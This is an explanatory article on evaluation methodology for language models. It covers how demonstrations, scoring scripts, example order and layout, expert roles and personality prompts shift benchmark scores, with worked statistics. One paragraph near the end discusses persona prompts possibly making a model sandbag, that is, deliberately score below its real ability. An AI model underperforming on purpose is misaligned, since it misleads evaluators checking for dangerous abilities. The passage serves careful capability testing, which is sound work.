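Demonstrations can raise a model's score on a math test without helping it solve the problems. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on the 1,319 word problems of GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that draws a box.

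For GSM8K, the scoring scripts in two public testing frameworks took the last number in the output, even when the model had put its answer in \boxed{}. An output that ended "\boxed{18}, which is 3 dollars per egg" would be scored as 3. The demonstrations ended in a plain sentence beginning "So the answer is", and the scripts read more answers correctly when the prompt included them. Few-shot prompts therefore seemed to beat zero-shot ones. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in \boxed{}, the zero-shot scores were the highest.

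Suppose a model solves the same 80 of 100 problems with and without demonstrations, but the scorer misreads 15 of the correct answers when there are no demonstrations and only one when there are.

| | Original scorer | Corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 65 | 80 |
| With demonstrations | 79 | 80 |
| Apparent gain | 14 | 0 |

A tester who sees only the left-hand column will report that demonstrations improve reasoning by 14 points. The tester can get the right-hand column without running the model again, but has to save the full outputs and rescore both sets with a script that accepts either layout.

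The tester should also read the outputs for problems whose result changed. In this example, 14 or 15 problems go from wrong to right, and each zero-shot output already contains the correct answer. If the demonstrations had improved the reasoning, those outputs would contain wrong answers. A few outputs that the scorer marked right are worth checking too, because a script that takes the last number can credit a wrong answer by luck.

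A third check is to use demonstrations that contain only a layout. If these raise a mathematics score, the gain comes from formatting. Cheng and colleagues replaced the question and the working in each example with "xxx" but kept the closing phrase "So the answer is". Under the original scorer, these examples still provided some of the benefit. When they removed that phrase too, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level.

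Demonstrations can change which problems a model gets right even when its total score barely changes. With the corrected scorer, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight of them, an accuracy of about 86% both times. Only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the demonstrations changed the result on 183 problems, 92 from wrong to right and 91 from right to wrong.

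If each of 183 changes is equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two totals varies by chance with a standard deviation of √183, or about 13.5 problems, which is one percentage point on GSM8K. The best gains Cheng and colleagues got on this test by carefully selecting examples were about 0.2 points, well within that range. A gain would have to be about two points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

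Examples did help weaker models reason better. After the correction, they still raised accuracy considerably for Llama 3.2 1B and for two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the examples provided intermediate steps that these models could not produce on their own, whereas newer models had been trained on many worked solutions.

### When a model needs demonstrations and when they do harm

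The opposite result comes from agent tests, in which a model takes a series of actions and sees the outcome of each. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) used 55 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. A typical task is to cool a lettuce and put it on a countertop. GPT-4o completed 89% of the tasks with examples in the prompt and 5% without. DeepSeek-R1, which produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers, fell from 84% with examples to 64% without.

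The standing instructions list the permitted actions. The example adds a complete record of one task, in which the agent opens numbered cabinets one at a time, finds a spray bottle and carries it to the toilet, with the simulator's reply after each command. A model could use this record to learn the exact form of a command, the habit of giving one command and waiting, or a search strategy. Zhou and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities. A tester could do so by describing the commands in full and leaving out the solved task. If the score recovers, the model could already plan and had only lacked the protocol for giving commands.

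On HotpotQA, where the model answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, removing the examples changed the five models' scores by between −1.8 and +5.5 points. Each question is worth 1.8 points, so no model's score changed by more than three questions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, removing the examples lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 34.6 points and raised Llama 3.1 70B's by 10.9.

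Misread answers can't explain the results of Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, because they restricted the output to "yes" or "no". They asked 28 models from 2023 and 2024 about conclusions that follow from rules with exceptions. One question was whether "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license" allow us to "defeasibly infer" that Mary isn't an adult. (The expected answer is yes, since the conclusion is reasonable even though it could be false.)

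Examples raised Llama 2 Chat 7B's score from 51% to 80%, and most of the other models with large gains had also started near or below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score without examples, fell from 96.5% to 89.7% with them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that examples clarify what kind of inference the question is about, and that for a model that can already identify it, they only add text that may distract the model.

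*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss. It tested whether 14 models could name the winner of a penalty shoot-out from the commentary, sometimes under odd rules, such as a point for every miss. Putting three solved examples in the prompt lowered mean accuracy from 94.6% to 81.8%. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without the examples, but scored between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules.

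The comparison isn't quite fair, because the few-shot questions came only from the half that the models had found hardest. But this can't explain the whole drop. The zero-shot error rate was 5.4%. Even if all the errors were in the harder half, the error rate there would be 10.8% and the accuracy 89.2%, seven points above the few-shot result. DeepSeek-R1 had made no zero-shot errors in either half.

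Albright and colleagues don't know the cause, but suspect that the models were unfamiliar with the layout, a series of questions marked "Q:" and answers marked "A:". They did not rule out that some answers, which had to appear in curly brackets, were misread. The models may also have copied the style of short sample answers and skipped the counting that the question required.

The table sets some of these cases side by side. The figures are percentages of questions or tasks.

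| Test | Model | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | GPT-4o | 5.5 | 89.1 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.6 | 83.6 |
| Rules with exceptions | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.2 | 79.9 |
| Rules with exceptions | Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Word problems (GSM8K), corrected scorer | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Shoot-outs, mean over seven sets of rules | DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 92.1 |

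Examples can teach a model the household simulator's conventions, which no model can work out from general knowledge, and the meaning of "defeasibly infer" if it hasn't learned the term. A word problem and the description of a shoot-out already state everything needed to solve them. On such tasks, examples can offer a capable model only a layout, and they can still lower its score if they distract it or if the layout suits it badly.

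All the models in these comparisons were released by mid-2025. Newer models have tended to need examples less, but they may still need them in an unfamiliar environment, so a tester should run the test both with and without examples. The zero-shot prompt should state the exact output format and explain any special terms or commands. Otherwise, the comparison will mostly measure the effect of poor instructions. For a default score, the tester should leave examples out unless the model's users normally include them. For a best elicited score, the tester should report the higher of the two results.

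### How many to use

A few examples are enough to show a layout and a list of possible answers. In Min and colleagues' tests, four examples clearly improved performance, and using more than eight added little. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of examples they gave two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, and in most settings the models did best with none.

More examples are useful when the model has to learn a rule from them. With the labels "foo" and "bar", only the examples showed what each label meant, and adding more examples helped large models more than small ones.

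The upper limit on the number of examples has also risen since GPT-3. GPT-4o's context held 128,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro's up to a million, enough for hundreds of examples or more. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested this with models that accept images as well as text. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples on nine of ten datasets. GPT-4o improved on most of them, but much less steadily.

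With a logarithmic gain, each doubling of the number of examples adds about the same number of points. If going from 10 examples to 20 adds two points, going from 500 to 1,000 also adds about two, but requires 500 more examples in every prompt. Asking several questions after the same block of examples reduces the number of long prompts needed, but it changes the test because each question then has the other questions in its context.

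Prompting with many examples makes most sense when the tester wants the highest score they can elicit from a model on a specialised task and would otherwise fine-tune it. The tester can try, say, 0, 4, 16 and 64 examples on a separate set of questions and stop when the score stops rising. Using the test questions to choose the number of examples would inflate the score.

### Which ones to use

Min and colleagues' results suggest that the examples should resemble the test questions, because using unrelated text instead lowered scores by up to 16 points. The results also suggest that the examples should together show every permitted answer. If all the examples for a two-way test are labeled "positive", the model sees only one of the two permitted answers.

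Researchers have proposed many methods for choosing examples, such as picking those most similar to the question, the most varied set or those with the longest solutions. For capable models on mathematics, these methods seem hardly worth using. Cheng and colleagues compared five published methods with random choice and with simply taking the top-ranked examples, using eight examples each time. Most results were no higher than the zero-shot score.

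Examples with better solutions, written by DeepSeek-R1 or the large model Qwen2.5-Max, generally led to somewhat higher scores than the standard examples, and in a few settings they also beat zero-shot prompting. But replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually lowered scores only a little, especially for the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5. In those cases, the model can't have been relying much on the content of the solutions.

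In an agent test the content of the examples matters more, so the tester should check each one against the instructions. Zhou and colleagues' sample prompt for ALFWorld instructs the model to use "move" instead of "put", which is not supported, but the solved task ends with a "put" command. Models still completed most tasks with this prompt, but a failure on the last step could come from copying the example.

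A model's score also depends partly on luck in which examples are chosen. Min and colleagues drew five random sets for most models and averaged the results, and the Google team used a different set for each test question. With one fixed set, any quirk affects every question in the same direction. The examples also need to be separate from the test questions, or the model may copy an answer.

### In what order

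Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels positive or negative. They used GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 0.1 and 175 billion weights. With the same four examples, some orders gave an accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

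Larger models' scores varied less with the choice and order of examples, though only on some tasks. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights averaged 93.9% on SST-2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On a task that required separating subjective sentences from objective ones, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Adding more examples raised the average score of the GPT-2 models but did not remove the variation.

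An order of examples that worked well for one model could fail with another. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. Between two sizes of GPT-3, the rank correlation of the 24 orders was 0.05, so how well an order worked with one size barely predicted how well it worked with the other. A tester therefore can't assume that an order from a published prompt will suit a new model.

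The bad orders mostly failed in the same way: the model gave nearly all the test sentences the same label. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues used this to choose an order without any extra answer key. They had the model generate new sentences of the same kind, labelled these under each order, and computed the entropy of the labels,

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where p(v) is the share of sentences that received label v. An order that produces 95 positives and 5 negatives has an entropy of 0.29, and one that produces 50 of each has an entropy of 1. Choosing the orders with high entropy raised the largest GPT-2 model on SST-2 from an average of 66.8% to 81.8%. The method assumes that the true answers are fairly evenly spread. If 95% of the reviews really were positive, it would favour the wrong order.

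These are old models, but the problem persists. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effect of choosing different examples from that of rearranging the same ones. It reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order, and that orders which work well everywhere are hard to find. In a multiple-choice or classification test, a tester can quickly spot a bad order by counting how often the model gives each answer. The tester can also reshuffle the examples for each question, so that no single order decides the whole score, or avoid the problem by using a zero-shot test.

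### In what layout

Changes that mean nothing to a human reader can also affect a score. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) cites an example from the researcher Armen Aghajanyan. He reported that an unreleased model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, rose by 6 to 10 points from the 40s when the options began with "(A)" instead of "A". This was a brief public remark with no published details, but a gain that large exceeds many reported differences between models.

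The order of the premises within a question can matter as much. Kirkpatrick and Sterken swapped the two premises in some questions, which doesn't change the logic. On one type of inference, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% when the more specific premise came first. But GPT-4 Turbo did worse with that change.

With a chat model, the tester must also choose between putting the demonstrations in a single message and presenting them as earlier turns of a conversation. "Q:" and "A:" lines suit a base model, but an instruction-tuned model more often receives a request followed by a reply, so the tester should try both formats before blaming the examples for a low score.

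The examples should use the answer format specified in the instruction. In Cheng and colleagues' prompts, the instruction specified a boxed answer but the examples ended in a plain sentence, so the model could follow either format, and the scorer could reliably extract answers from only one of them. Before a full run, the tester can put about 20 outputs from each condition through the scorer and check the extracted answers against their own reading of the outputs.

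## Assigning a role in an ability test

The companies that sell language models recommend instructions such as "You are a world-class physics expert", even though that sentence contains no physics. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Wharton School, cites Google's advice to assign a role, Anthropic's template for an expert tax analyst and OpenAI's for a world-class Python developer. The thinking is that experts are right more often than other people, so a model that writes like an expert should be right more often too.

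This fits the account of a prompt as evidence about a hidden character. Suppose a model answers half the time as a competent character who scores 80% and half the time as a careless one who scores 50%, for an average of 65%. An expert role that doubles the odds of the competent character raises its share to 67% and the average score to 70%. Now suppose instruction tuning has already raised the competent character's share to 95%. Doubling the odds then raises that share only to 97.4% and the average score from 78.5% to 79.2%. So even an expert role that works as intended should help a well-trained assistant much less than a model that often answers carelessly.

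### What the early studies compared

Salewski and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had two models, Vicuna 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, answer questions in various roles. The models did better as experts in the question's subject than as experts in another subject. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, point out that the study had no baseline without a persona. Without one, a tester can't tell whether the right role raised the score or the wrong role lowered it. For example, if a model scores 60% on physics questions with no role, 60% as a physicist and 55% as a historian, the five-point gap between the roles exists only because the historian role lowered the score.

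Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, found gains over a prompt with no role. They fitted each role to its task, even telling the model that it was a coin in a coin-flipping puzzle. They attributed the gains to the model reasoning step by step when it played a role. If so, a model that already reasons step by step has little to gain from a role.

Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found no overall improvement. Picking the best role for each question after seeing the results raised the score, but they could not reliably predict the best role in advance. Picking afterwards would raise the score even if roles had no effect. For example, a model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly in any role has an 89% chance of answering it correctly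 in at least one of ten.

In *Bias Runs Deep* (2024), Gupta and colleagues found that roles can also lower scores. Models did worse on reasoning tests when the prompt told them to answer as a member of certain demographic groups, such as people with a disability. A demographic label doesn't indicate how well someone reasons, so these losses probably come from stereotypes in the training text.

### How large a gain has to be

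Many of the reported effects are only a few points, which is within the noise of a short test. GPQA Diamond, one of the tests in the Wharton report, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field get 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts with access to the web get 34%. If a model gets 70% right, the standard error of its score is

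√(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) = 0.033

or about 3.3 points. This is roughly how much the score would typically vary if the test had used a different 198 questions of the same kind. For the difference between two separate scores, the errors combine to 3.3 × √2, or about 4.6 points. A gain of two points is less than half of that.

The tester can do better with a paired comparison, which checks how each question's result changes. A question that is hard without the role is usually hard with it, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. On 198 questions, a two-point gain is a net gain of four questions. If the role changed 20 results, 12 from wrong to right and eight from right to wrong, the net gain would be four. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, the net result would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions, so chance could easily produce that gain.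 Even if the role changed only four results, all for the better, four such changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

GPQA Diamond is too short to establish a two-point gain with one answer per question, even with pairing. Basil and colleagues asked every question 25 times under each prompt, which gives each question a success rate with the role and another without it. The tester can average the 198 differences between these rates. If the differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 10/√198, or 0.7 points, which is small enough to detect a two-point gain. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gain is still doubtful.

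Twenty-five answers to one question give the tester little information about how the model would do on others. Treating the 4,950 answers as if they came from 4,950 questions would therefore understate the standard error, putting it at 0.65 points for a 70% score.

### Expert roles on questions with an answer key

Basil and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on GPQA Diamond and on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro in engineering, law and chemistry. They gave the models no demonstrations. The roles included world-class experts in eight subjects, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

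No expert role reliably improved any model's GPQA score, even when the expert matched the subject of the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing significant from an expert role, and the report cites nine significant losses. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did somewhat better in five expert roles. For instance, it gained 8.9 points as an engineering expert (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model in the same family, showed no such gain.

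The only significant gain on GPQA was 9.8 points (p = 0.005), by Gemini 2.5 Flash in the role of a young child. Eleven roles and six models allow up to 66 comparisons on each test. If no role had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this small would be about 28%. Basil and colleagues call the result a quirk of the model, but it may be due to chance.

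Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran a broader comparison and found a few more gains. They gave nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families 27 tasks, totalling 21,575 questions, on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. Some expert roles stayed the same for a whole task, such as "an expert in biology". A separate model wrote the others to suit each question, at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

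The expert role significantly lowered scores on 0% to 22% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best result was for Llama 3.1 70B with experts at the middle level of detail, where scores rose on 37% of the tasks (10 of 27) and fell significantly on none. Gemma 2 27B with the most detailed experts did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%. Across all models and tasks, experts written for each question raised scores significantly on average, while the gain from experts fixed for the whole task was not significant.

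This advantage may come mostly from hints in the descriptions written for each question, rather than from playing an expert. "An expert in modular arithmetic" reveals which method to use. In another task, the model had to answer from a passage that contradicted well-known facts. A sample role for that task was an expert in applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is the instruction for the task. To separate the two effects, a tester could give the same hint without a role, such as "This question is about modular arithmetic", and see whether the gain remains.

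Smaller models can lose a lot of accuracy when given a role. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights on MMLU. The table gives their accuracy in percent. "Random role" is the average over all 12 roles in the study, which included writer, mathematician, critic and safety monitor. The two R1 models were trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

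| Model | No persona | Expert role | Random role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

All five models did worse in an expert role. Two of them lost about 20 points, and a random role lowered scores nearly as much, so most of the drop seems to come from having a role at all. In a separate comparison, a long role description lowered the score from 71.6% to 66.3%, and a minimal one to 68.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that a role puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

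At least part of the largest loss, Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 77.3% to 21.8% on the social science questions, probably has another cause. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. To score clearly lower, a model must either avoid correct answers it can identify or give answers the scorer can't read, and the second seems more likely in a small model. A role can change the layout of an answer just as demonstrations can, so testers should count unreadable outputs before concluding that a role has damaged recall.

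### Names, colours and other irrelevant details

A model's score on an ability test shouldn't depend on the name or favourite colour the prompt gives it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this with 12 names and six colours. For each task, they compared the lowest-scoring name or colour with the no-persona baseline. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drops were almost 30 points. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

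Taking the lowest of 12 scores exaggerates the effect of a typical name. Suppose each name changes the results on 50 of a task's 500 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The difference from the baseline then has a standard deviation of √50, or about seven questions, which is 1.4 points. On average, the lowest of 12 such scores will be about 2.3 points below the baseline, even though no name has a real effect. A 30-point drop is far too large to explain this way. Irrelevant details also lowered scores significantly when Luz de Araujo and colleagues averaged over all of them, so picking the lowest score doesn't fully explain the harm.

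In 3% to 14% of the tasks, however, every name or every colour beat the baseline. A favourite colour can't help with algebra, so the gain must come from the extra sentence in the prompt or from a change in how the model writes its answer. The same could be true of an expert role. A tester can check by also testing an irrelevant persona as a placebo. If "You are an expert in math" raises the score no more than "Your favorite color is green" does, the gain didn't come from the expertise.

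Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to make the models ignore irrelevant details. One method told the model in the prompt that such details should not affect its answer. Another had the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer with one. A third combined the two. These methods made Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B more robust but lowered the scores of smaller models. Revision also made the answers less responsive to relevant details, presumably because the first answer was still in the context.

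### Open-ended answers

Some tasks have no answer key, so a person or another model has to rate the answers. On these tasks, an expert role is more likely to raise the score, because raters can reward tone, layout and detail as well as correctness.

Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test with open-ended questions in eight categories, and had the model Qwen3 32B rate the answers from 1 to 10. In one example, the task was to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. Without a role, the model wrote two plain sentences and got a 7. Given the role of a writing expert, it added a subject line and a numbered list of the points to comment on, and got a 9.

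They conclude that expert roles consistently improve writing, but their main results don't bear this out. With an expert role, the writing score rose for only one of the five models, Qwen2.5 7B, from 7.2 to 7.3 with a margin of about 0.5. It fell for the other four. The evidence is better for science questions and reasoning, where four of the five models improved. Mistral 7B got worse in every category, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. On one probability question, it gave the right answer without a role, but as a mathematics expert it counted nine ways to roll a total below three with two dice. (There is one.)

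For the R1 models, every role raised the average scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the subject. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the extra text in the prompt, which is the kind of effect a placebo is meant to detect.

Roles had a clearer effect on whether a model answers at all. On JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to obtain harmful answers, giving the model the role of safety monitor raised its refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9%.

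Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested how assigning a role affects separate qualities of an answer. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each question without a role, as a generic expert, and in specialist roles that two automatic methods picked. The better method shortlisted roles whose descriptions resembled the question, then had a second model, Gemini Flash, choose one. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the anonymised answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

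| Quality | No role | Role from the better method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Up-to-date correctness | 3.95 | 3.91 |

The overall scores were almost the same, 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one, because greater depth largely made up for the loss of clarity. Which prompt scores higher therefore depends on how the tester weights each quality. The prompt with a role scores 0.07 points higher in a simple average that leaves out clarity and 0.06 points lower in one that leaves out depth.

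The effect of a role also depended on the kind of question. With a role, the model did slightly better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain (4.40 against 4.38), but worse on requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation (4.32 against 4.44). Xiao and colleagues found that answers in a specialist role were longer and often contained more caveats and technical terms, which can suit a worried patient but make an explanation harder to follow.

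"Accuracy" in this table is one model's rating of another's answer, so it isn't comparable with the share of correct answers on GPQA. Professional wording or length alone may influence the rating when the judge model can't check a claim. The depth score has the same weakness, because a role that encourages specialist terms will produce text that looks deep.

### Why the findings conflict

The studies differ in what they ask the model to do. An expert role can't supply a missing fact, but it can change the style of an answer or indicate which method to use. This would explain why it did little for factual questions on GPQA and more for advice to patients. But the effect also varied among subjects that all require knowledge. In the tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, expert roles helped or made no difference in history, and hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering.

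The models tested also differ. The early gains came from models of 2023, which often reasoned carefully only when prompted. Later models mostly do this by default, like the invented model whose competent character already has a 95% share. But the models' age can't fully explain the difference, because Zheng and colleagues found no overall gain by 2024, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did gain in the 2025 tests. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 earlier papers on roles and found that 15 had tested only OpenAI's models, often without specifying which.

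The baseline is another source of disagreement. The Wharton tests used a system prompt that began "You are a very intelligent assistant" both with and without the physicist role, which may leave less room for a gain than a baseline with no system prompt. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, replacing Llama 3.1 8B's default system prompt with an empty one lowered its MMLU score from 68.4% to 64.0%. A role that brought the score to 66% would be a gain of two points over the empty prompt but a loss of more than two points from the default.

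The scoring method also affects the result. A judge may give credit for a confident tone, which an answer key doesn't. A scoring script may count a refusal or an unexpected layout as a wrong answer. In the Wharton tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash often refused to answer as an expert in an unrelated subject, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. It refused 10.56 times out of 25 on average (42%). If it got 70% of the remaining questions right and each refusal counted as an error, it would score about 40%. A judge rating the same refusals for honesty might give them high marks.

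Basil and colleagues found that a role could dramatically raise or lower performance on an individual question even when the total score barely changed. Someone who tries an expert role on only a few questions may therefore see a large improvement or a large loss.

For a default score, the tester should leave out the role unless the product's normal prompt includes one. For a best elicited score, it is worth trying a few expert roles and a clearer description of the task on a separate set of questions. Basil and colleagues think clarifying the task is a better use of effort than assigning roles. The models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so the results are a weak guide to how a newer model will respond to a particular role.

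### Personality instructions

A persona instruction can also describe a temperament. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, told five models to answer as someone high, medium or low in each of the Big Five traits, then gave them standard tests. They also tried some combinations of traits. The table shows percentage accuracy on MMLU without demonstrations. The mixed character is low in conscientiousness and agreeableness and high in neuroticism.

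| Model | No persona | Low conscientiousness | Low agreeableness | High neuroticism | Mixed character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.6 | 67.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8 | 69.8 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5 | 58.9 | 52.6 | 51.8 | 57.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.0 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 87.8 |

The instruction to show low conscientiousness lowered GPT-4.1's MMLU score by almost 17 points but DeepSeek-V3's by only about one. Fitz and colleagues describe the effect on general knowledge as substantial, which is fair for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B but not for the two strongest models in the table. No instruction raised any model's score by more than 0.1 points, and high conscientiousness raised none of them, so telling a model to be thorough doesn't seem to make it know more.

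The mixed character's instruction also includes low conscientiousness, yet GPT-4.1 lost only half a point when playing it. If playing a careless person prevented the model from recalling facts, adding two more unhelpful traits should not restore its recall. The large loss therefore seems to depend on the exact instruction. Perhaps the model gives careless answers on purpose when the description consists only of carelessness, and a longer description weakens this effect. Reading the outputs would show whether the answers were wrong, missing or in a layout that the scorer could not parse.

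Personality instructions had larger effects on questions whose answers depend on attitude as well as knowledge. On a set of questions about everyday morality, an instruction to be low in agreeableness lowered the scores of all five models by 20 to 32 points. GPT-4.1 fell from 71.4% to 41.3% on these questions but lost less than a point on MMLU. An unkind and selfish character will approve of things that are wrong according to the answer key, so many of these errors come from following the instruction.

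On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, an instruction to be highly extraverted lowered every model's score by three to nine points. An instruction to be medium on all five traits raised every score, by 2 (DeepSeek-V3) to 12 points (Llama 3 8B). A model playing a neutral character may be less likely to tell people what they expect to hear. The extra text alone might account for some of the gain, so an irrelevant instruction of similar length would be a useful control.

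### A low score from a character who knows little

In the Wharton tests, o4-mini did worse on GPQA in all three low-knowledge roles, and GPT-4o did worse as the four-year-old. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as the four-year-old and as the layperson. These results don't show that the models are weak at science, because a model that faithfully plays a four-year-old should get doctoral chemistry questions wrong. The same weights produce the higher score when the model isn't given the role.

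As a rough approximation that ignores lucky guesses,

score in the role = share of questions the model can answer × share of those it answers correctly in the role

A model that scores 35% in a role may be able to answer 70% of the questions but get half of those wrong in character, or it may be able to answer only 35% and ignore the role. Comparing the score with the no-persona baseline distinguishes the two cases. If the model scores 70% without the role, the 35-point drop measures how far it followed the instruction.

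Fitz and colleagues raise the possibility that a persona could make a model sandbag, or score below its real ability. This matters most to a tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability. A low score from a model playing a careless or ignorant character isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability, and it doesn't lower the highest score the tester has obtained from the model.

The score also doesn't show how a real person of that kind would do, because models only partly imitate ignorance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned their models roles with six levels of education, from none to graduate school. Each extra level raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, or about 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest. On a test of physics or law, real people without any schooling would trail graduates by far more. Accuracy followed the expected order of education in 51% to 88% of the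 tasks for the largest Llama and Gemma models, whereas the Qwen models mostly showed no clear relation.

To find out why a model scored low in a role, a tester can sort its outputs into correct, wrong, refused and unreadable, then ask the failed questions again several times without the role, each time in a fresh context. If the model now answers a question correctly almost every time, it already had the ability to answer it.

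## Giving a personality questionnaire and shifting the answers with a persona

Fitz and colleagues found that a persona instruction can make a model's answers to moral questions less kind. To see whether the instruction has also produced the intended character, a tester can have the model fill out a personality questionnaire by rating statements about itself. However, a model that rates itself as kind may still behave unkindly in other tasks.

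Most such questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

### From ratings to a trait score

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used two inventories that ask for ratings from 1 to 5. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short descriptions, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". The IPIP-NEO has 300 statements, 60 for each trait, and is free for anyone to use. The BFI is quicker to run, but the IPIP-NEO also covers 30 narrower facets, such as trust and orderliness. The researchers avoided the popular Myers-Briggs test because of doubts about its reliability and validity.

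A tester can present each item in a fresh context or all the items in one conversation. With fresh contexts, no answer can influence another, so the order of the items can't matter. But the model can't see its earlier answers, whereas a person filling in a questionnaire would remember theirs. In a single conversation, the model's earlier ratings act as demonstrations, and it may copy them.

The tester must also decide how to read the answer. Serapio-García and colleagues computed the probability of each permitted rating and took the most probable one. When a model's probabilities weren't available, they used software that allows only a permitted rating as output. If a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 30%, taking the most probable rating records a 4, although the average over many sampled answers would be 3.8. The method also hides refusals, because a model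 that would otherwise reply that it has no personality has to give a number.

Testers who read the rating from freely generated text can see such replies, but then have to decide how to handle them. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) left out the 6% to 10% of answers that didn't follow the required format. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues discarded a whole run if it contained one invalid answer. Leaving out single answers can distort a score if a model refuses mainly one kind of item, such as those about cruelty. Discarding whole runs avoids this, but the remaining runs may be unusual.

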